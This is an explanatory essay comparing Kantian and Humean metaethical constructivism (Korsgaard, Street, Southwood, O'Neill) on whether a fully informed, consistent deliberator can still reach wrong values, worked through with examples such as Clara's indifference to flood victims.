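# Kantian and Humean constructivism on whether idealized deliberation can reach wrong values

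## Constructivism about values: the background

Metaethics is the study of what value judgements are about and what, if anything, makes them true. Constructivism in metaethics is the view that truths about value, and about what people have reason to do, consist in what follows from the standpoint of creatures who already value things. Constructivists think that some value judgements are true and others false, but they deny that the true ones match facts that existed before anybody cared about anything.

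Constructivists divide into two camps, named after Immanuel Kant and David Hume. Christine Korsgaard is the leading contemporary defender of the Kantian version, and Sharon Street developed the Humean one. The two camps disagree about whether sound reasoning would lead everyone to some of the same moral values, whatever each person cared about at the start. The disagreement is sharpest when someone knows all the relevant facts, reasons without error for as long as she needs, and still ends up with values that look wrong to nearly everyone else. Whether a constructivist can call her mistaken, and in what sense, depends on which camp is right.

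### Which comes first, the valuing or the value

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether they are pious because the gods love them. Street asks a secular version of the question: do we value things because they are valuable, or are they valuable because we value them? The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* also gives versions about reasons and about right and wrong (are some acts wrong because we take them to be wrong, or the other way round?).

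Realists hold that value comes before valuing. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) defines realism as the view that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Her list of these attitudes includes desires, approval and disapproval, unreflective tendencies to feel that one thing calls for another, and conscious or unconscious judgements about what is good or right. Constructivists hold that valuing comes first, and that no truth about value is independent of the whole set of these attitudes.

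Realists can accept that some moral truths depend partly on what people want. Street's example is the claim that Hitler was morally depraved. Its truth depends in part on his attitudes, since it would have been false if he had valued peace and universal human rights. But realists hold that, given what Hitler did value, he was depraved whatever stance he or anybody else takes on the matter, now or after reflection.

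A constructivist need not think that believing something valuable makes it so. Street asks the reader to consider a view on which a person has a reason exactly when she would judge that she has it in reflective equilibrium, that is, after adjusting her judgements to one another until they fit. On that view, a person can have a reason she has never noticed, and can be sure of a reason she does not have. The truth of any single judgement depends on what she values or would come to value on reflection, but not on whether she now makes that judgement. Constructivists can therefore allow for some error about values, and the question is how much.

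The which-comes-first question does not sort philosophers perfectly. Quasi-realists such as Simon Blackburn side with the realists on it but reject their account of what a value judgement is, and several older forms of subjectivism agree with constructivism. Some critics think constructivism is just one of those older views under another name. Still, the question marks the division that matters here, between people who think there is a standard outside all our valuing that our values can fail to meet and people who think there is no such standard.

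Constructivists have two main objections to the outside standard. Street argues that natural selection has heavily shaped what humans value, and that realists cannot give a good account of how this influence relates to the independent truths they believe in. If there is no relation, evolution has probably pushed most of our judgements off track. If there is one because selection favoured ancestors who could detect the truths, the realist is relying on an evolutionary hypothesis that Street thinks is bad science. She presents her argument as conditional on an evolutionary account that she thinks is sound enough in outline to build on, though she doubts its details. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), Korsgaard thinks that even if it is a fact that deception is wrong, realists still have to explain why that fact binds someone who is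 tempted to deceive. Realists have replies to both objections, but the Kantians and Humeans in this dispute were not convinced by them.

### Reasons and standpoints

Much of the debate is about reasons. Southwood, in *Constructivism About Reasons*, characterizes normative reasons roughly as considerations that count in favour of some response, and distinguishes them from motivating reasons, which explain what a person in fact does. In an example from Street, quoted in Walden's *Practical Reason Not as Such* (2018), a friend once lent her a car, and she experiences this as counting in favour of doing the friend a favour now. Suppose Leo lent Ruth his car two months ago and now wants her help moving house on Saturday. The loan is a normative reason for Ruth to help if it really counts in favour of helping, which it can do even if she has forgotten it. If she helps only because she hopes to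 be offered lunch, then lunch is her motivating reason.

Reasons matter to a discussion of values because many philosophers in this area suppose that any claim about what is good, right or just can be restated as a claim about reasons. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, calls this assumption "reasons fundamentalism" and finds that Street's theory rests on it. On this assumption, explaining what makes claims about reasons true also explains what makes all the other claims true.

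A person's practical standpoint is the whole set of her value judgements, from which she assesses any further one. Ruth's standpoint contains her judgement about Leo's loan, along with judgements about friendship, her free Saturdays, honesty, and many things she has never put into words. Street distinguishes valuing from wanting. Wanting a doughnut is an attitude to one object, whereas valuing, in her sense, is typically experiencing one quite specific feature of the world as calling for another specific thing, as Ruth experiences the loan as calling for the favour. Street does not separate valuing something from judging it to be valuable.

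Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, states constructivism more exactly with what she calls the practical standpoint characterization. As Schwartz and Velasco (2019) put the idea, the truth of a normative claim consists in its following from the practical point of view. Kantians and Humeans disagree mostly about what follows from a standpoint. Southwood doubts that the definition should rest on standpoints at all, and bases it on standards of correct reasoning instead. Since Kantians and Humeans both have to say which standards a reasoner must meet, his proposal changes the wording of their dispute more than its substance.

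The standards in question can be formal or substantive. A formal demand, such as consistency or coherence, concerns how a person's judgements fit together, whatever they are about. Suppose Ruth judges that she absolutely must help Leo on Saturday and knows that she can do so only by cancelling a trip, yet sees no reason to cancel it. An observer can tell that something is wrong with this combination without having any opinion about favours or trips. A woman who judged that she absolutely must ruin Leo, but saw no reason to take the one step that would do it, would violate the same demand. A substantive value has definite content, such as respect for other people. Ruth could apparently meet every formal demand anyone has thought of and still have no respect for other people, though Kantians deny that this is really possible.

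### Rawls, and how much to construct

The word "constructivism" came into moral theory with the political philosopher John Rawls, who in 1980 gave a set of lectures titled "Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory". He was worried about a practical problem, that citizens of a modern society hold moral views they cannot reconcile. If each side claims to see an independent moral truth, it can only accuse the others of failing to see it. Rawls proposed a different sort of objectivity. He imagined people who must agree on principles for their society without knowing who they are in it or what they most care about. He called this situation the original position, and their ignorance the veil of ignorance. In the 1980 lectures he insists that these people do not see a prior moral order any better than we do, because no such order exists. The principles they would choose are the principles of justice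 because they would choose them.

His earlier example of gambling, which both Southwood and Greif use, shows the structure. If people make a series of fair bets, the resulting division of the cash is fair, whatever it is, because there is no separate standard it could fail to meet. A criminal trial does have a separate standard, namely whether the defendant did it, so even a faultless trial can convict an innocent man. A realist thinks that reflection about values resembles the trial, in that one can do everything properly and still get it wrong, while a constructivist thinks that at some level it resembles the betting.

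Constructivists differ in how widely they apply the idea. Rawls applied it only to justice. Thomas Scanlon, another well-known constructivist, applies it to right and wrong. On his account, an act is wrong when any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Both accounts take some reasons for granted and don't try to construct them. Rawls relies on whatever reasons free and equal citizens have to seek fair terms of cooperation, and Scanlon relies on the reasons people have for rejecting a principle. Scanlon thinks nobody could construct all reasons, because reasoning about reasons needs some substantive judgements to work on.

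Street calls views like these restricted constructivism. A realist could accept Rawls's whole account of justice and still give a realist account of the reasons it rests on. Street wants a thoroughgoing constructivism, on which all reasons come from the standpoint of the person who has them. This is why formal demands matter so much to her. If a thoroughgoing constructivist assumed at the start that respect for persons is a value, a realist could ask what makes it one, and the constructivist would have no constructivist answer.

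Street presents the step from restricted to thoroughgoing views as a simple extension of range. On her general definition, every constructivist says that certain judgements are correct when they survive a certain kind of scrutiny from the standpoint of certain further judgements. The thoroughgoing constructivist lets the further judgements be everything else the person judges. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a university course, contains a good objection to treating the step as a simple extension. A restricted view requires the further judgements to be *correct*. Scanlon's test, for example, would be worthless if people rejected principles for bad reasons. A thoroughgoing view cannot impose this condition, since nothing outside the person's judgements could make the starting ones correct. So a restricted constructivist can say that somebody reasoned perfectly from bad premises,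 but a thoroughgoing constructivist, on the face of it, cannot.

The same handout raises a doubt about whether Korsgaard holds a thoroughgoing view of Street's type. Street writes as if she and Korsgaard shared a theory and disagreed only about what follows from it, and most later discussion has adopted her framing. This is a convenient way to set up the disagreement, but Korsgaard might not describe it that way.

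### The dispute

Kantian constructivists hold that at least one substantive moral value follows from every possible practical standpoint, because practical reason itself requires it. Humean constructivists hold that none does, so what a person has reason to do depends on the attitudes she happens to start from.

The Kantian needs only some shared moral core, though accounts of the position sometimes make it stronger. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, the Kantian guarantees that everyone converges on a single set of reasons. Taken literally, that would mean that Ruth and a stranger have the same reasons, which no one believes, and Korsgaard herself allows that a person's particular roles and attachments can give her obligations that others lack. The term "Kantian" has also narrowed since Rawls, who used it for a view about justice alone. "Humean" here means the position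 that Street set out between 2008 and 2012. By 2016 she was exploring the idea that every agent faces a problem to which an ethics of compassion is the best answer, which is much closer to the Kantian position.

In the example of Ruth and Leo's car, a realist, a Kantian and a Humean can all agree that the loan gives Ruth a reason to help on Saturday, but they disagree about what makes that true.

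For the realist, it is true because kindness calls for a return, and would do so even if no one had ever felt that it did. Ruth's sense that she owes Leo something is her recognition of this, and if she felt nothing, she would be failing to see something true. Street would point out that we should expect natural selection to give creatures like us a readiness to repay good treatment, whether or not there is a truth for it to track.

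A Kantian begins with what Ruth commits herself to simply by deliberating about Saturday. On Korsgaard's account, anyone who deliberates has to ask whether her principle could be a law for every agent, and has to value the capacity for rational choice in others as well as in herself. A policy of always taking help and never returning it does badly on the universal law test, and it treats Leo as a convenience. So Ruth has a reason not to brush him off, whether or not she is fond of him. It is less obvious that a Kantian can derive the specific judgement that *this* loan is a reason to do *this* favour. Much of the detail probably has to come from the friendship.

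The Humean thinks the judgement is true entirely because it follows from Ruth's other values and the fact that Leo lent her the car. She cares about the friendship, thinks badly of people who take and never give, and would be ashamed to be one of them. If she has forgotten the loan, or is too irritable this morning to remember what she cares about, the Humean can tell her that she is wrong about her reasons. But suppose Ruth remembers the loan, and nothing in her values, however long she reflects on them, gives Leo's kindness any weight. Then, for the Humean, the loan gives her no reason to help him.

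## What it means for an idealized deliberation to be mistaken

If nothing in Ruth's values gives any weight to Leo's kindness, a Humean will not say that she is mistaken about her reasons. That may not seem so bad, since Leo loses only some help with the boxes, but a constructed case with more at stake makes the problem plainer. Clara thinks that suffering calls for relief, but also that outsiders, anyone not among her own people, do not matter. When a flood across the border leaves thousands of outsiders homeless, she sees that these judgements conflict. She thinks the matter through under ideal conditions, with no errors in logic and as much time as she needs. She knows all the relevant facts, including that the outsiders feel cold, hunger and grief just as her own people do. She concludes that her first judgement was too broad, and that only her own people's suffering calls for relief.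 Her values now fit together, no further fact would change her mind, and she is indifferent to the outsiders.

Most people will feel sure that Clara has made a mistake. It is harder to say what the mistake was, partly because of the word "ideal".

### Two meanings of "ideal"

Sometimes "deliberating ideally" means reasoning correctly in every respect, which includes giving every consideration the weight it really has. Nobody who did that could end up with the wrong values, and realists can agree. Southwood remarks that it is natural to think of correct reasoning as responding properly to reasons that exist before and independently of our reasoning about them. A realist who thinks this way will say that Clara did not deliberate ideally, because the outsiders' suffering is a reason to help them and she gave it no weight.

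In this sense of "ideal", anyone can accept that ideal deliberation never goes wrong without becoming a constructivist. Realists and constructivists will still disagree about whether reasoning is correct because it identifies the reasons we have, or we have those reasons because correct reasoning arrives at them.

In its other sense, "ideal" stands for a description we could check without knowing any truths about value, such as "informed, consistent and patient". Clara fits this description. In this sense, it is a real question whether an ideal deliberator can have the wrong values, and realists, Kantians and Humeans answer it differently.

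The two senses are easy to confuse. A person who insists that a truly ideal deliberator would never abandon flood victims has usually gone back to the first sense, since he is using the outcome to decide whether the deliberation was ideal. The word "rational" is ambiguous in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines metaethical constructivism partly in terms of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. If "rational" there means "consistent and well informed", Clara may well be rational. If it means "responsive to the reasons there are", she is rational only if she has no reason to help the outsiders, which is the point in dispute. A thoroughgoing constructivist cannot use the second meaning anyway, because she wants to explain all reasons, and Southwood points out that her explanation would be viciously circular if it already relied on some.

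### Four kinds of error

An *execution error* is a mistake of fact, logic or means-end reasoning that someone makes while deliberating. Greif retells Street's example of a creature that values only its own survival and comes across a plant it doesn't know is poisonous. If the creature judges that it has reason to eat the plant, it is wrong, because the plant is poisonous and the creature values its survival. A creature that valued only its own death would be right to make the same judgement.

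Someone makes a *coherence error* when she keeps a value that her other values rule out. Street's example is a smoker called Alex, who has weighed the pleasure of smoking against his future health and decided in favour of smoking. But he also thinks he has strong reasons to accomplish certain things in his seventies, and he will need good health to do them. Alex may know everything about tobacco and still care less about his health than his other values require.

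A person makes a *starting-point error* by deliberating from values that are themselves wrong, even if those values are consistent and the person knows all the facts. In a case from Southwood, a man intends to kill someone and believes that he can do it only by putting arsenic in her coffee, so he forms the intention to do that. His means-end reasoning is faultless. If he also has no values that count against murder, he has made no coherence error either, and any error in his deliberation lies in the values he started from.

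A *specification error* is made by whoever sets up the idealization. They idealize in the wrong way, or from the wrong standpoint, so the result does not settle the question. Suppose Ruth is driving to an unfamiliar town and wonders whether to buy a map. What a fully informed Ruth would do is no guide to what the actual Ruth should do, because the informed Ruth knows every road and has no use for a map. It would be better to ask what the informed Ruth would advise the actual one to do.

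*Applications in Metaethics* gives an example in which someone deliberates from the wrong person's standpoint. In a version adapted to Ruth and Leo, Ruth judges that Leo has conclusive reason to go to Rome, and flying is the only way to get there. By Ruth's lights, then, Leo has a reason to fly, but he may not actually have one, since he may have no interest in Rome. However well Ruth deliberates, she can only work out what follows from her own values, and the question is about Leo's reasons. The handout uses the example against Street, who moves from what follows by a person's own lights to what that person really has reason to do. Since this step fails when Ruth judges on Leo's behalf, something must explain why it succeeds when she judges for herself. The handout argues that only a substantive assumption about reasons could explain this, although Street says that her theory makes no such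 assumptions.

Clara made no execution error, because the description of the case excludes it. Her final values do not conflict, so she seems to have made no coherence error either, although how she got rid of the conflict needs another look. The three views differ most obviously on starting-point errors. A realist thinks they are possible and can survive even ideal deliberation. A Humean thinks there is nothing for a person's values, taken as a whole, to be wrong about. A Kantian agrees, but thinks Clara must have missed something in her own standpoint.

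### The cake, the trial and the bets

Fair betting is one of three examples Rawls gives. In another, two people share a cake by having one cut it and the other choose. The fair result is equal shares, and we can say so without mentioning the procedure. The procedure secures that result because the cutter expects to be left with the smaller piece if she cuts unevenly. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice. His example of imperfect procedural justice is the criminal trial, since no set of rules guarantees the right verdict, and his example of pure procedural justice is fair betting.

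Neither cutting the cake nor placing the bets gives an unfair result if people carry out the procedure properly, but the reasons differ. We could check the cake by weighing the two pieces, whereas we can check the bets only by asking whether somebody cheated.

Suppose informed, consistent and patient people always ended up caring about outsiders. A realist could welcome this, since it would suggest that ideal deliberation, like the cutting of the cake, reliably finds a truth that was already there. A constructivist has to think that ideal deliberation, or whatever it represents, makes the values right. Korsgaard draws the same distinction between "procedural realism" and "substantive realism". Procedural realists think moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for arriving at them, while substantive realists think the procedures are correct because they track moral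 truths that exist independently of them.

The realist thinks Clara deliberated well and still reached the wrong values. On this view, the outsiders' suffering gives her a reason to help, whatever she or anyone else thinks. She began with one true judgement and one false one, saw that she could not keep both, and kept the false one. No fact about the flood and no rule of logic determined which she should give up. The realist will therefore say that she made a starting-point error and that her careful thinking spread it to the rest of her values. The realist need not suppose that she would have discovered the error by thinking for longer.

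Street's evolutionary argument challenges this diagnosis. The realist can blame natural selection for Clara's partiality towards her own people, but he must then explain why similar influences did not shape our concern for outsiders. Until he does, he cannot claim to know that Clara is the one who is wrong.

Constructivists who rely on the betting model also face a difficulty, because a bet has to take place before anyone owes anything. If Ruth would have won ten pounds from Leo in a card game that they never played, he does not owe her ten pounds. Yet constructivists usually appeal to deliberation that nobody carries out, since nobody has full information or unlimited time. Ronald Dworkin made this kind of objection to Rawls, arguing that a merely hypothetical contract gives us no independent reason to think it fair to enforce its terms. Southwood replies that Rawls was not asking anyone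 to honour an imaginary agreement. On Southwood's reading, the original position makes vivid a way of reasoning from liberal democratic premises, and it supports a requirement to treat other people in certain ways. This seems a good defence of Rawls, but it means that the imagined procedure was never what made his principles correct, so constructivists have to say what does.

### Procedures, standpoints and standards of reasoning

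Constructivism is still usually defined as the view that a judgement about reasons is true if it would emerge from some specified procedure, such as reflecting on one's desires and asking whether one can endorse them. Properly carrying out this procedure, even hypothetically, always leads to the truth. Because the truth is by definition whatever the procedure produces, the risk lies in specifying the wrong procedure.

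Some philosophers have doubted that people who favor different procedures are disagreeing about the nature of reasons, since their dispute looks like an ordinary moral disagreement. Southwood answers with an example from cricket. One person thinks a batsman is out when the umpire gives him out, and another thinks he is out when the bowler's appeal is louder than 100 decibels. They could be disagreeing about what being out consists in, and Southwood thinks philosophers can disagree in the same way about what it is for something to be a reason. One might hold that reasons come from a procedure of pure means-end reasoning, and another that they come from a procedure that also scrutinizes a person's ends.

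The cricket example also illustrates a specification error. A man with a sound meter could follow his procedure perfectly and still be wrong about who was out. The rules and customs of cricket settle which procedure counts, but it is much less clear what could settle whether reasons come from means-end reasoning alone.

Street thinks a procedure is only a device for working out what follows from a standpoint. Guardo quotes her definition of a reason in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. It says that a true judgement about a person's reasons is one that "withstands scrutiny", meaning that the person's other judgements and the non-normative facts entail it and do not rule it out. As Greif stresses, this entailment is not a psychological process, and it holds even if the person never reflects. So for Street, the truth about Clara's reasons depends on what Clara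 values but not on what she concludes. Her deliberation is like a trial in this respect, with her own commitments in place of the facts about the crime.

On Street's account, a hypothetical deliberation can reach a false conclusion, for example through a simple slip. Clara's case suggests that even a deliberator who fits the ideal description could reach one, because consistency is not enough. She could have removed the conflict in her values by giving up either judgement. Southwood explains that we can read rules of reasoning in two ways. Read with *narrow scope*, the means-end rule requires the would-be poisoner, given his aim and his belief, to intend to use the arsenic. Read with *wide scope*, it only forbids him to have the aim and the belief without that intention, so he could satisfy it just as well by giving up the plan to kill.

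Southwood argues that Street needs narrow-scope rules, since rules that only forbid combinations of judgements never imply that a person must make any particular one. But if we apply narrow-scope rules to Clara's starting values, she must judge both that she has a reason to help the outsiders and that she has none. Street resolves such conflicts by giving priority to whatever a person holds most strongly and most centrally. If Clara's concern about suffering went deeper than her dismissal of outsiders, she gave up the wrong judgement by her own standards, so she made a coherence error after all. If the dismissal went deeper, she made no mistake on Street's view.

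Deliberation can also change the values it starts from. Greif imagines a person with five value judgements who wrongly concludes that one of them is incorrect and drops it, then wrongly drops another and adopts a new one. Different reasons now follow from her values, and on Street's account these really are her reasons. Greif objects that this makes what is right for her depend on her mistakes. An ideal deliberator would not make these mistakes, but her values might still change for other reasons during a long reflection. Anyone who appeals to her final verdict therefore has to specify whether it should be faithful to the values she started with or the ones she ended with.

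Southwood thinks Street's definition leaves out too many constructivists. Among other things, it ties constructivism to the idea that one cannot break the rules of reasoning and still count as valuing anything, which Rawls and Scanlon do not seem to accept. He proposes instead that constructivists explain reasons in terms of correct reasoning. Certain standards make reasoning correct, and these standards do not depend on the reasons they help to explain. They might be demands of coherence, rules for how to deliberate, or substantive norms made up of reasons of some other kind. A thoroughgoing constructivist has no other kind of reason to draw on, so she can use only the first two.

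On Southwood's account, someone who meets every standard of correct reasoning must reach the truth. But "informed, consistent and patient" is a list that philosophers drew up, and it may leave a standard out. If it does, a deliberator could meet every standard on the list and still be mistaken. Southwood's account therefore gives us the most useful question to ask about Clara, which is whether she failed to meet some other standard of reasoning.

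This raises the question of what makes something a standard of correct reasoning. Southwood considers several answers and worries that each turns constructivism into a more familiar theory. If social conventions set the standards, constructivism is a form of naturalism, on which facts about reasons are ultimately natural facts. If the standards are basic truths about how people must reason that nothing further explains, constructivists have accepted something close to realism. In that case we could be wrong about the standards in just the way realists think we can be wrong about values, and a group of well-meaning philosophers could all have the wrong list.

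Kantians say that Clara's list leaves out a standard of correct reasoning, Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles that could be laws for everyone. Southwood finds it highly implausible that this is a standard of reasoning, unless such standards already involve reasons, which would make the explanation circular. He contrasts Kantians with the constructivists he calls Hobbesians, among whom he includes Street. They accept that a person can give himself a reason to commit murder just by having the wrong attitudes and reasoning well from them. Philosophers call this "bootstrapping", and Southwood thinks accepting it is hopeless.

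Southwood only sketches his own suggestion, which is to begin with a modest set of standards and use them to explain reasons that are relative to a standpoint. We can say without objection that the poisoner has a reason to use the arsenic relative to his murderous standpoint. Objective reasons would then come from standpoint-relative ones by a process that "launders" out whatever produces the bootstrapping. If Clara's dismissal of outsiders is among her deepest values, she would have no reason to help the flood victims relative to her own standpoint. Whether she still has an objective reason depends on what the laundering removes. If it removes her dismissal of outsiders, he will have to explain why without assuming that outsiders matter.

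## The Kantian account: values every deliberator is committed to

Kantians think they can explain what Clara did wrong without assuming that outsiders matter. They argue that anyone who deliberates, whatever she cares about, commits herself to valuing other people. If they are right, Clara's indifference conflicts with her own commitments. Whether this is believable depends on the steps of the argument. The best-known version comes from Korsgaard's lectures *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), which she later expanded into a book. She has since given a second argument, and Onora O'Neill has offered another that assumes less about the people deliberating.

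### Why a deliberator needs a law

Korsgaard starts from the claim that people, unlike other animals, can step back from an impulse and question it. On Saturday morning, Ruth finds that she badly wants to stay in bed instead of helping Leo move. Once she notices the wish, she no longer simply acts on it. She has to decide whether to, and for that she needs a reason. Korsgaard doesn't assume that Ruth knows her own mind perfectly, since she thinks we can be as wrong about our own minds as about anything else. Pendlebury (2025), in *Kantians Desire*, discusses critics who object that the image of stepping back makes our desires look like alien forces with no connection to our reason, though many of them doubt that Korsgaard meant it that way.

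Korsgaard holds that the word "reason" stands for a kind of success, and that an impulse is a reason if it survives reflection. She rejects realism, including the claim a realist might make that Ruth can look at her wish, or at the prospect of a warm bed, and see that it is worth acting on. It doesn't help to say that the wish gets its authority from something else, because Ruth can question that too.

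To reflect on an impulse, though, Ruth needs a principle to judge it by, and here Korsgaard follows Kant. A free will cannot take its principle from outside itself, and Kant counts a person's own desires as outside the will. But without a principle the will has no reasons, including any reason to adopt one principle over another. Kant's solution is that the principle only has to be a law. The categorical imperative is to act only on a maxim that you could will to be a law, where a maxim is a principle that joins an act to its purpose. Ruth doesn't need a prior reason to accept this requirement, because it requires nothing more than having a principle at all.

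Korsgaard illustrates the test with three maxims based on an example from Plato: I will keep my weapon because I want it; I will refuse to return your weapon because I want it; and I will refuse to return your weapon because you have gone mad and may hurt someone. Only the second is bad. Its purpose is harmless in the first maxim and its act is right in the third, so the fault must lie in how it combines the two. Korsgaard says that in one sense this makes realism true, since a good maxim has a structure that makes it fit to be a law. But we find out whether a maxim has that structure by asking whether we can will it, not by detecting a value in the world. Her "procedural realism" relies on this procedure.

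The argument so far doesn't establish morality. Korsgaard distinguishes the categorical imperative, a name she uses more narrowly than most Kantians do, from what she calls the moral law, which permits a maxim only if every rational being could accept it as part of a workable scheme of cooperation. The categorical imperative requires a law but doesn't settle whom the law covers. Someone could treat each passing desire as a reason and so behave like what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls a wanton. She could also adopt a law that covers only the interests of her own life, and be an egoist, or one that covers only some limited group. Korsgaard accepts that her argument is, up to this point, "in one sense empty", and Clara, whose law covers her own people, can accept the argument this far.

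### From practical identity to humanity

According to Korsgaard, the range of a person's law depends on how she thinks of herself. When you deliberate, it seems to you that something over and above your desires chooses between them, and you regard the principle you choose by as an expression of yourself. Korsgaard calls this self-conception a *practical identity*, a description under which you value yourself and find your life worth living. Most people have a jumble of them. Ruth is a woman, a friend of Leo's, perhaps a nurse and a Methodist, and each description gives her reasons. Obligations come from what an identity forbids. We can say that a psychiatrist doesn't betray her patients' confidences without adding that she *ought* not to, because the rule is part of the role. Obligations are strictest when breaking them would take away an identity that a person cannot bear to lose.

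This still leaves what Korsgaard calls an element of relativism, because people in different societies have understood themselves very differently. A person who sees herself as a soul in the eyes of God must not sin, while one whose identity is her reputation in some small social world must not do anything that would dishonour her. Korsgaard thinks that our idea of moral wrongness belongs to the Enlightenment, when people came to see their identity as a relation to humanity itself.

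Korsgaard's next step is the most important one in the Kantian case. Suppose Clara values herself above all as a member of her people. She can ask why it matters whether she lives up to that, since she might have grown up across the border, and some people emigrate and stop thinking of themselves as belonging where they were born. Part of her answer will mention things she loves about her people, but part of it has nothing to do with them in particular. She needs *some* conception of who she is, because without one she would have no reasons, and a reflective creature cannot act without reasons. This need comes from her being human, by which Korsgaard means the kind of animal that has to act on a conception of itself.

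So if Clara thinks it matters whether she lives up to her identity, she must think it matters whether creatures like her have identities and live up to them. She must therefore value her own humanity. Unlike her nationality, her humanity is an identity she did not acquire and cannot give up. Korsgaard sees this as a new version of Kant's argument that the things we choose are good only because we care about them, so in treating them as important we must be treating ourselves as important.

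Korsgaard also applies the argument to communitarians, who complain that liberal philosophers picture people as "empty selves" and who insist that people need ties to particular communities. Someone who argues this way, she points out, is making a plea on behalf of all human beings. His own ties now matter to him partly because human beings need ties, a reason he could not get from any one community. Clara need not be a communitarian, since she might just love her people and have no theory about it. Korsgaard would reply that Clara only has to ask the question, and that a person who reflects without limit will eventually ask it.

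Korsgaard thinks that Clara could not act on the answer that it doesn't really matter what human beings do, because if no identity mattered she would have no reasons for anything. The conclusion is therefore conditional. If there are any reasons for action, we must value humanity for its own sake. Critics have attacked the move from being a condition of all value to being valuable, but the conditional form explains why Korsgaard thinks that every deliberator is committed to the conclusion, because anybody who is deciding what to do already assumes that there are reasons.

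### Other people's reasons

Clara might accept all of this and value only her own humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes Korsgaard as arguing, roughly, that this would be incoherent, since the outsiders are human too. But in the 1992 lectures Korsgaard rejects the appeal to consistency. Consistency can make Clara admit that a flood victim's humanity gives the *victim* reasons, just as her own gives her reasons, but it cannot make the victim's reasons into reasons for Clara. Each could go on pursuing her own ends without contradiction. Korsgaard adds that even if the appeal worked, it would show only that Clara owes it to herself to treat the victims well, not that she owes them anything.

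Korsgaard herself replies that reasons are not private to begin with. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could not be a language that only one person could ever understand. Suppose I use "S" to name a sensation that I could not describe to anybody in any other way. Whenever I feel like saying "S", I am right, because nothing would count as getting it wrong. But a word has a meaning only if one can misuse it. Korsgaard reads this as an argument that meaning requires two parties, one to lay down how to use the word and one to follow or break that rule.

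Korsgaard thinks that reasons work the same way. To say that something is a reason is to say that one *should* act on it, so someone must lay down this requirement and someone must be able to fail to comply. Within one person, the reflecting self and the acting self can fill these roles. But Wittgenstein's argument rules out only a language that is incommunicable in principle, so I can make up my own language as long as I could teach it to you. Similarly, she thinks that I can bind myself with a reason only if I could also bind you.

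In one of Korsgaard's examples, I call your name in the street. You can walk on, but you will now be ignoring me, and you will probably call back that you are late for an appointment, answering my reason with one of yours. In another, you are tormenting a stranger, who asks you to imagine yourself in his place. You see that you would resent the treatment and think that your tormentor had an obligation to stop. That obligation would come simply from your being a person, and the stranger is a person too. You could escape this conclusion only by thinking that tormenting you would be terrible because you are *you*. Korsgaard claims that nobody ever really manages this, because in hearing the stranger's words as words and not as noise, you have already acknowledged that he is someone.

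An egoist will object that we are just susceptible to pressure from one another, and that this psychological fact doesn't turn anyone's demands into reasons for us. Korsgaard answers with the case of the tormentor, which she takes from Thomas Nagel. It does seem better than the example of the name, because the tormentor draws the conclusion from a claim he would make on his own behalf. Still, understanding what a man says seems much less than sharing his reasons. Korsgaard partly addresses this gap in a footnote, where she says that other people's demands are like our own inclinations. We have to consider them as possible reasons, but we may rightly decide that something else outweighs them.

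### The house and the agent

The argument from humanity depends on what a person must value in order to act, whereas Korsgaard (2009), in *Self-constitution*, relies more on what it is to act at all. *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution* says that she has to show that the principles of practical reason are constitutive of agency, that these principles entail moral ones, and that people can nevertheless act irrationally and immorally. Explaining bad actions is a separate problem, because if an action must conform to a principle in order to be an action, it is not obvious how anyone could violate the principle by acting.

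A *constitutive standard* is one that applies to a thing because of what the thing is. Korsgaard's main example is a house. The function of a house is to provide shelter, and timber and tiles become a house when somebody arranges them to keep out the weather. Anyone who asks why a house should keep out the weather has not understood what a house is. Some standards for houses are not constitutive. If the neighbours complain that a house is an ugly colour, the builder can reply that he doesn't care about colour and has still built a house. He cannot say the same about shelter, because if he doesn't care whether the thing shelters anyone, he is not trying to build a house.

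If action has standards like this, Ruth cannot ask why she should care about them whenever she is acting. This attracts thoroughgoing constructivists to the approach, because a constitutive standard gets its authority from the activity it governs.

Korsgaard thinks there are two such standards. An agent has to be effective, because she makes things happen, and autonomous, because she makes them happen *herself*. The hypothetical imperative, which tells us to take the means to our ends, is the standard for being effective. If Ruth decides to be at Leo's by nine and takes no step towards getting there, she has only wished to go. The categorical imperative is the standard for being autonomous. If a craving for sleep keeps Ruth in bed and she hasn't endorsed it on any principle, the result was produced by something in her rather than by Ruth herself. By acting on principles, people unify their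 various impulses and become single agents who can produce their own actions. Korsgaard calls this *self*-constitution because agents, unlike houses, build themselves by meeting the standards they need to meet in order to exist.

Korsgaard argues that we have to act on principles, because nobody can will something for one occasion only and take the decision to have no bearing on similar occasions. If Ruth identified with whichever impulse was moving her at the time, there would be no difference between her and the impulse, and so nobody to do the willing. A reason to act now therefore has to count on similar occasions too. That gives Ruth a law, though perhaps only one for herself. To get from there to morality, Korsgaard again appeals to the public character of reasons. Someone who acts over time has to share reasons with her own later selves, and Korsgaard thinks that she can also share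 those reasons with other people.

The later argument is therefore stronger against someone who doubts she needs any principles than against someone like Clara, whose principles leave people out. In both books, Korsgaard's argument about Clara depends on whether reasons are public.

### Principles that everyone could follow

O'Neill avoids both the claim about what all valuing presupposes and the highly idealized picture of rational agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she asks what reasoning has to be like for beings who are rational but also limited, vulnerable and dependent on one another. Instinct, providence and law do not coordinate such beings in advance. To offer each other reasons at all, they need to rely on principles that the others could follow. This *followability* is the minimum requirement for anything to count as reasoning. O'Neill's answer to Southwood's worry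 about where standards of correct reasoning come from is that people who have to reason with others and have nothing else to go on need standards they can share.

From this she concludes that a group of agents cannot coherently adopt a principle that would destroy or undermine the agency of some of its members, so they cannot all accept principles of harming, coercing or deceiving one another. Suppose Leo tells Ruth that the move will take an hour when he knows it will take all day. His deceit works only because Ruth doesn't know what he is doing, so she cannot agree to the principle he is acting on. If everyone deceived others whenever it was convenient, people would stop believing each other and deceit would stop working. Coercion excludes its victim more directly, since someone acting under a serious threat is following another person's plans instead of their own.

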